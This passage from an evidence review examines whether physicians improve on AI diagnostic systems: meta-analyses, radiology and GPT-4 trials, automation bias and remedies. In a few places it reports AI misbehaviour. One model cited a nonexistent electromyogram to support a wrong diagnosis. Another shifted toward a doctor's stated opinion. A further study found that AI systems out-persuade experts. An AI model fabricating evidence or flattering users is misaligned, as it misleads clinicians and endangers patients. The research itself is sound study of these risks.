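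Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, people had to meet the same requirement on each to improve on the AI's accuracy: they had to correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. They did so easily on the bird task but not on the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. If they are right, that would count against the idea that experts can add value by supervising a system that has become better than them.

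The averages may not hold in a hospital. Some experiments tested doctors, but others tested students or people recruited online. The type of participant made no statistically significant difference, but that doesn't show that experts and novices behave alike. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any single workplace. Finally, the comparison is tilted slightly against the combination because it uses the higher of two measured scores as the standard, and the higher score is partly due to luck.

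Few of the experiments can have used a modern language model, because they appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence about people who make the final decision with input from a classifier. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether this arrangement is better.

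### Whether people can learn when to rely on the system

Participants in these experiments typically had little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the usual experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten of the papers included a condition in which people learned the right answer after each case.

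Berger and colleagues estimated an average g of 0.12 where people received this feedback and −0.17 where they did not. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it made none, which is weak evidence that it did.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the average g was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both, it was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. This might explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations. A radiologist told that the system flagged a ragged edge cannot tell whether that is a good reason until she has learned how such cases turned out.

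The positive estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and no experiment randomly assigned whether people received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the factors in the original meta-analysis. In the three experiments for which they had case-by-case data, people moved towards the better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

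Feedback is harder to provide in medicine than in a bird-labeling study, where participants can see the answer within a second. A radiologist may wait two years to learn whether a spot was cancer, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked how nearly 400 radiologists' reliance on an AI tool changed as a hospital system introduced it. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and the radiologists read more than 100,000 scans during the rollout. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, and the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

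The radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's flags because they had learned that the flags were usually right, or because they had more scans to read and stopped looking as hard. Mortality is also a crude measure of accuracy, since many missed or falsely reported clots will not change whether a patient dies. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

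Another way to get synergy is to have the person and the AI judge each case independently and combine their answers with a formula. Berger and colleagues, citing work by Mark Steyvers and others, point out that synergy is well documented under this arrangement. The formula can weight each answer by past accuracy, and because the physician never sees the system's answer, she cannot override a good one or copy a bad one. The method works only if her judgment adds something, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that it may add little if she has seen the same image as the system.

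### The experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far radiologists fall short of the best possible use of an AI's probabilities. They hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had seen. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

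Most participants saw each patient only once. To learn how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same patient, the researchers had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. Another 35 read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it.

The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85 on the two main categories of abnormality. This means that if you pick one patient who has the abnormality and one who does not, the AI gives the higher probability to the patient who has it 85% of the time. It scored higher than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

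The experts did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make their answers more accurate on average. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%. The experts were also about 4% slower with the AI.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

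To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the log-odds rule in which people can give each source too much or too little weight:

log-odds (with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's report) + d × log-odds (her own estimate).

Someone who weighs the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own assessment (*d*). In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. If a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's report is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by six, she should move to 60%. With the estimated weights, she moves to only 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

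Automation neglect alone would not make anyone worse off, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat the AI's report as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a more general form of correlation neglect, and it can make people move in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, the radiologist puts the chance at 60% and the AI reports 30%. The AI's report should lower her estimate, because the AI usually reports more than 30% when an X-ray looks that suspicious to her. If she treats the report as independent, she will raise her estimate instead, because 30% is well above the base rate. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI reported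 between 20% and 60%, although they should have lowered them.

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough. They would gain on the cases where they already move in the right direction and lose more on the others. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's answer. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has proposed a similar division of labour. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he would have the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

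Few X-ray findings have a definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. The results held under several other ways of defining the right answer, but they still measure agreement with experts. The specialists had the clinical history and the AI did not, which if anything made the AI look less accurate. The participants read about as accurately as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so low effort probably doesn't explain the results. Only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, so most did not distrust it.

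### Physicians with a chatbot

Unlike CheXpert, a language model can discuss a case and give reasons, so physicians might make better use of its help. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tested this with GPT-4 in two randomised trials. *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* describes the first, in which 50 physicians diagnosed six unpublished cases and half the physicians had access to ChatGPT. The model alone did better than the doctors who could consult it.

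The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested how well physicians decide what to do next for a patient, which depends on more than the diagnosis. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through up to five written cases drawn from real patients. Half had only the usual references, and the rest could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the answers using rubrics developed by experts.

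Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, the gap was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The trial therefore found clear augmentation, but no sign of synergy or that the physicians had lowered the model's score. The comparison between GPT-4 alone and physicians with GPT-4 is imprecise because the model produced only 25 answers, five for each case. The confidence interval for that comparison ranges from the model scoring 7 points lower than physicians with GPT-4 to 9 points higher.

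Some accounts of the trial have overstated its results. GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it was not statistically significant (P = 0.074), but Stanford Medicine (2025) announced that the chatbot had outperformed them. Physicians with GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-4 alone, but the Greek news site Flash.gr, in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη παίρνει καλύτερες αποφάσεις από τους γιατρούς*, presented the combination as better than either alone.

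The scoring gave credit for good points but did not penalize bad ones, so a physician who submitted every good point from the model's answer plus one of her own would have outscored it. On average the physicians did not outscore the model, so they either left out some of its good points or never obtained them. They may not have obtained them because the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, and most of the physicians did not use such models every week. Because bad points went unpenalized, the scores also make it hard to tell whether assistance is safe. In a separate analysis, 4.2% of the answers from physicians with GPT-4 carried a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% from those without it, while a medium likelihood was less common with GPT-4. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 assistance made little or no difference to harm.

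Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote more, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for answer length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points. Some of the gain may have come from spending more time on each case, which a hospital could arrange without an AI system.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up trial on diagnosis, varied the order in which the physician and the model gave their views. According to Flash.gr, doctors did better on critical decisions when the model gave its assessment first, and the model often shifted towards the doctor's opinion when the doctor went first. If so, a physician who enters her own diagnosis before asking for a second opinion should not take the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

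### The case for leaving the physician out

In August 2026, the health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue from this research that AI alone is likely to give better care than either physicians or physicians with AI. They limit the claim to cognitive work: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" such tasks by 2030.

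Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes four studies of AI in medicine. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians and at lower cost, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

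These four studies compare AI with unaided physicians, so they support the claim that AI can beat such physicians at particular tasks. The essay's more controversial claim is that adding a physician to a superior AI makes care worse. It bases that claim on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. It also cites people's reluctance to follow algorithms and the loss of skill among physicians who use AI.

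Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to catch them. The arithmetic supports him, since for a physician to do more good than harm at that accuracy, the share of wrong answers she corrects would have to be more than 999 times the share of right answers she spoils. But no study has shown that a system is right 99.9% of the time across a physician's ordinary work, and the best accuracy figure for the models in the essay's diagnostic examples is far lower.

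The evidence on hybrids also comes mostly from one arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and may change it for any reason. It does not test arrangements in which a physician may change the answer only because of a fact missing from the record, or in which a formula combines the physician's independent opinion with the AI's. The *Nature Medicine* trial is consistent with physicians adding little to the model's score, but it did not find that they lower it.

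The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. Most of the studies used simulated cases, and rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone in clinics. A few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with atypical features. Language models can still behave unpredictably when someone deliberately tries to mislead them. Surgery, childbirth and other physical work will still need people. The essay concludes, as quoted by epocrates, that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable".

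### The authors' interests and the replies

Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that Baker-Butler is his research assistant. It also objects that a press release described an opinion essay as a peer-reviewed study. In another article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla disclosed his investment in a company co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. He therefore has money in the hybrid model too, though such a company could cut its costs greatly if it no longer needed the doctors.

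These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose and described their evidence. They do not affect the separate findings of Vaccaro and colleagues or Agarwal and colleagues. The oncologist Vinay Prasad wrote that many *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that rebuttals by writers without conflicts of interest would be welcome if the journal applied the policy to everyone. He thought it entirely possible that doctors will worsen outcomes by overriding AI, but saw little use in arguing about the future when the journal could help doctors decide what to do tomorrow.

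The American Medical Association objected to the essay's picture of medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, conceded on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks but said that medicine is not a collection of tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The association's new framework makes physicians responsible for weighing the evidence against each patient's circumstances and goals. That responsibility is a good reason to keep a physician involved in the patient's care, but it is not a reason to let her change the system's reading of a scan. She could accept the reading and still help the patient decide about surgery.

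Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that better scores on measures of the care process need not lead to healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. But the clinicians in the trial were working with the AI, so the result casts as much doubt on AI-aided care as on AI alone. A hospital that wants to know which is better has to compare patient outcomes under each.

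The cardiologist Eric Topol made a related objection, that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing there, and says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds those tests back.

A commenter on Prasad's post suggested that physicians may add so little in these experiments because someone has already collected the facts of each written case, removed the contradictions and kept what matters, leaving the physician nothing to correct. In a clinic, a physician may be the only one to notice that a diagnosis copied from note to note for ten years was wrong from the start. The study by Brodeur and colleagues addresses part of this objection, because it used emergency records that nobody had cleaned up for the model. But doctors and nurses had examined those patients and written the notes. A fair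 test of autonomous care would have the AI obtain the history and examination findings itself.

### Chess

Emanuel and his co-authors also use chess to predict what may happen in medicine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Medical Economics' account of the essay, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. If both dates are right, human help may have remained useful for up to 12 years after unaided people could no longer win.

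The best-known success for a human-computer team came in a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, which allowed players to use any computer help they liked. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers beat a field that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in steering several programs and comparing the suggested moves, while others give more of the credit to the programs and to preparation before the games. The result alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

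Chess suggests that a human partner can remain useful for a while after the system becomes the stronger player, at least if the partner is unusually good at working with it. But chess is a poor guide to how long this will last in medicine, because a chess program has the whole position available to it, while a medical system often depends on someone else to find out what is wrong with the patient.

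## Why experts rely on advice too much or too little

To improve on a stronger system, a person has to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Experts rely on advice both too little and too much. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while physicians in other experiments accepted diagnoses that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Some people accept advice to save effort, which can be rational, but people also misjudge advice even when they try their best.

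### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well admitted business school applicants would do. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and the actual results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the model more readily than in the human, although both had made errors.

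Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received a number as advice and could revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured reliance as

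weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, sees advice of 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm. But national security professionals who made forecasts for work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

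The two results are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had watched the model make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm's record. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared the algorithm with advice from other people, and the preference for it weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. So someone can trust an algorithm more than a stranger's advice but less than her own judgment. An expert who uses a system every day has a well-developed opinion of her own and many chances to see the system fail, so both results suggest that she will often rely on it too little.

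The task also matters. In a later review, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues pooled 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task does not require treating someone as an individual. Many people think medicine does require this, even for tasks such as reading a scan, where the best answer may depend only on the image.

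Experts can be right to discount advice, since their own first answers are better than a novice's. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes clinicians who made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear and then saw the answers of a strong AI system, which differed from theirs in 499 cases. Professors switched to the AI's answer in 66% of their disagreements with it, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When clinicians of any rank accepted the AI's answer, they were right 96% of the time. When professors rejected it, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases, about the same rate as senior residents, who were right in 14 of 30. The professors rejected the AI's answers more often but were no better at choosing which ones to reject. Some of their rejections may still have done no harm, because the AI could have been wrong too.

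### Experiments with planted errors

A good system makes few mistakes, so researchers who want to study how people respond to wrong advice usually have to plant it. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the AI. Its suggestions were accurate in all six cases for half the physicians and contained errors in three cases for the other half.

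In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerves fail to signal properly to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is usually fatal, and cited results from an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles. The physicians' case file did not include an electromyogram.

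Physicians who received flawed AI advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate advice. The newsletter AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, and notes that the physicians were free to ignore the AI or reject its suggestions. The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it can't show how much the course helped because all of them took it.

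The 11.6-point gap may also overstate the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had correct suggestions for the same three cases. A physician who never opened the AI might also have scored below that group. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, it averages about 23 points on each, but some of that comes from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2023 study by comparing clinicians with their own unaided performance. According to Bihorac, 457 clinicians in 13 US states evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked alone.

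Greater expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes inaccurate. When the advice was wrong, 27% of radiologists gave an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 41% of physicians with less training in reading X-rays.

All these experiments measure how much damage a wrong answer does, but not how often a real system would give one. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the AI was wrong in half of the cases for the group with flawed advice, so it was not a superior system. If wrong advice lowers performance by 23 points wherever it appears, and a system is wrong in one case in 20, the average loss is a little over one point. Good advice in the other 19 cases could easily make up for that. The average is less reassuring when errors are systematic, because the same group of patients may then suffer most of them.

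### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI system is bad when they see what happens to their patients. The two experiments included a total of 223 physicians, recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

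In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
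| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Because the physicians followed the labels, they saw little evidence that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, they left an average of only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. A hospital that acts on every AI recommendation can have the same problem, because it never sees what would have happened otherwise.

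The lack of a comparison group is only part of the explanation. Among the patients labeled "low sensitivity" in the second experiment, physicians treated about 11 and left about 19 untreated. The two groups recovered at the same average rate, yet the physicians rated the drug at 47. They seem to have paid attention to how many treated patients got better and too little to how many would have got better without the drug. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in people who were not doctors.

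The physicians' behaviour is easier to defend than their ratings. They knew nothing about the invented disease, and most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. They did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they suspect that physicians would have taken the outcomes more seriously if it had been described as, for example, "experimental". But a physician who reasonably follows an unfamiliar system should revise her opinion of a drug when untreated patients do equally well.

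### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

In the first of these experiments, neither physicians' reported attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients. Other studies have also found a gap between doctors' opinions of AI advice and their use of it.

In the experiment reported in *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate regardless of the label, so a low opinion of AI did not keep them from following wrong advice that carried the AI label. A similar experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, and participants rated it higher when it carried the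 AI label.

More recent evidence suggests that labelling advice as AI or human makes little difference. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, senior doctors with teaching posts. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Treating the two sources alike is appropriate if they are equally accurate. If the AI is more accurate, doctors who do this rely on it too little, and if it is less accurate, they rely on it too much.

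Doctors may not know how much AI influences them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. An AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses they chose. But doctors' reports of how useful they found the AI's explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

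We should therefore be careful with surveys. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over a conflicting result from a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% would have followed the algorithm. The students were answering a question about who ought to decide, so their answers do not show how they would react to a confident diagnosis on a screen.

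The content of advice may affect people's trust in it more than its source does. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, members of the public found health advice somewhat more credible if it came from a nurse than from an AI. Whether the advice matched their expectations made a bigger difference, particularly when the risks were high. Experts might react differently, but if they also favor advice that matches their expectations, they will tend to reject a superior system's advice when it is most valuable, which is when the right answer looks wrong to them.

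### When the adviser argues well

A language model can also generate persuasive arguments for a surprising answer. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The experts were the ones doing the persuading, so these comparisons don't show how well a physician would resist an argument about her own field. But the results make it risky for her to treat a convincing argument as a sign of truth.

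An adviser's convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if the adviser is more convincing when right than when wrong. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. If its arguments convince a physician in 60% of cases when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, her being convinced multiplies those odds by 3. The chance that the answer is right rises to 96%. Now suppose an equally accurate but more persuasive system convinces her in 95% of cases when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Her being convinced then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 90% to about 90.5%.

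It makes some sense to judge a colleague by how well she explains her diagnosis, because people who cannot argue for their diagnosis often do not know the subject. But a language model can write a fluent case for either of two competing diagnoses. In a study by Ben Shitrit, Idan and Volevich, physicians rated real-world answers to medical questions. Their satisfaction did not correlate with how accurate or relevant the cited literature was, and the researchers concluded that satisfaction alone may be a poor way to validate such tools.

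Arguments seem to influence people most before they have formed a view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department of its own research, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

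Qazi and colleagues' case of the woman with drooping eyelids suggests that checking the evidence an AI cites is a better test of its argument than whether the argument feels convincing. The AI's argument depended on an electromyogram, and a physician could see that there was none in the file. This check does not depend on how well the AI writes, but it works only for claims the physician can verify separately. It would not have helped if the AI had described the real symptoms accurately but given them the wrong weight.

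### What a remedy has to change

Most proposed remedies aim to reduce over-reliance, which is easy to do by making people more suspicious of all advice. The table shows why this can backfire, using the 260 disagreements from the earlier scan example. The system was right in 180 of them and the physician in 80.

| Her response to disagreements | Right advice accepted, out of 180 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 80 | Right decisions, out of 260 |
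|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of all advice | 144 | 64 | 160 |
| After a general warning, accepts 60% of all advice | 108 | 48 | 140 |
| After a selective warning, accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 144 | 32 | 192 |
| Accepts everything | 180 | 80 | 180 |

The general warning prevents 16 cases of over-reliance but also makes her reject 36 correct answers, so she makes 20 fewer right decisions overall. An experimenter who counted only how often people accepted wrong advice would report the warning as a success. The selective warning is the only measure in the table that leads her to more right decisions than the 180 the system gets on its own.

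No remedy has clearly worked best in experiments. In their review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven papers in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance less appropriate and six with no explicit effect.

### Explanations and displayed evidence

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system's explanations help users spot its mistakes, as people often assume, with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made all advice more persuasive.

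A hospital might still want explanations that have this effect if the system is accurate enough. If a system is right 90% of the time and explanations raise accuracy by 6.3 points in those cases, they improve overall accuracy unless they lower it by more than 57 points in the other 10%. With a system that is right half the time, a loss of more than 6.3 points in the cases it gets wrong would outweigh the gain. The same explanation can therefore be useful with a superior system and harmful with a mediocre one, even though it never helps anyone tell good advice from bad.

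Other explanations have had little effect. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, showing clinicians which areas of the X-ray the biased model had used restored little of their lost accuracy. AI suggestions influenced the intensive care doctors no more when they came with a simple explanation, a list of how much each patient feature had mattered. In the X-ray experiment where all the advice was correct, physicians were most accurate when advice with an AI label came with marks on the image, and the benefit was largest for those who were not radiologists. But without any wrong advice, the experiment could not test whether the marks would also have led them into errors.

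Showing people the underlying evidence, by contrast, lets them judge the answer without relying on the system's argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight claims with an AI's help. Participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents behind the verdict. They could then use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. They overwhelmingly called the documents their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right.

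The participants opened the documents less often when the AI also gave an explanation in words, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those with less trust went to the documents. This is a problem because the people most likely to accept a wrong answer were also the least likely to see what was wrong with it.

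How easily people can reach the evidence may also matter. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that linked to sources, although they clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have helped mainly because the researchers had chosen trustworthy sources. A link to a weak or irrelevant source could reassure people just as much if they never open it.

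Seeing the evidence probably helps experts more than the public, since experts can judge what a document or a scan shows. Evidence is also more likely than an explanation to reduce over-reliance without making experts reject good advice, because it should usually support right answers better than wrong ones. But Warren and colleagues did not test experts or a system that was better than its users.

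### Stated uncertainty

A system can also signal uncertainty with a percentage or with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Warren and colleagues cite several studies in which such signals reduced over-reliance. Whether the signals do this without also making users doubt good advice depends on which answers the system attaches them to.

Suppose the system that is right on 900 of 1,000 scans hedges on half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. It then hedges on 140 scans and is right on 90 of those, or 64%. If the physician is right on 80% of those scans, she does better using her own reading when the system hedges. She might do worse than 80%, though, because the scans the system hedges on may also be the hard ones for her. If the system instead hedges on a random fifth of its answers, a hedged answer is as likely to be right as any other, and the warning reduces over-reliance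 only by making her doubt every hedged answer, right or wrong.

People can also misread a well-placed number. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, for example, took a middling probability as a sign of disease. Even a calibrated percentage helps users only if they know how it relates to the evidence they have already seen.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Many researchers recommend that the physician record her own answer before she sees the system's. In a review for *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode asks developers to build this step into their software. It lets the physician think without the system's influence, and the results at Columbia suggest that she would otherwise defer more.

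It is less clear that an expert makes better decisions when she records her own judgment before seeing the AI's. Bihorac reports that the 70 physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that gradually became less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy, even though it should have been especially useful there.

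Current evidence suggests that answering before seeing the system's advice reduces reliance on both good and bad advice. A person who has committed to a diagnosis has a reason to defend it, which is a disadvantage if the system is usually right when they disagree. Answering first may be more useful with a peer-level system, because keeping her own answer then doesn't make her less accurate on average.

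Answering first also gives the hospital an independent reading to compare or combine with the system's, provided the system has not been given her answer. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given her list, compared with 3% when it went first. The procedure is also hard to enforce. Six of the 70 physicians, all in the group that was supposed to answer first, did not follow it strictly, for example by pasting in only the case and leaving out their own answers.

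### Giving people some control

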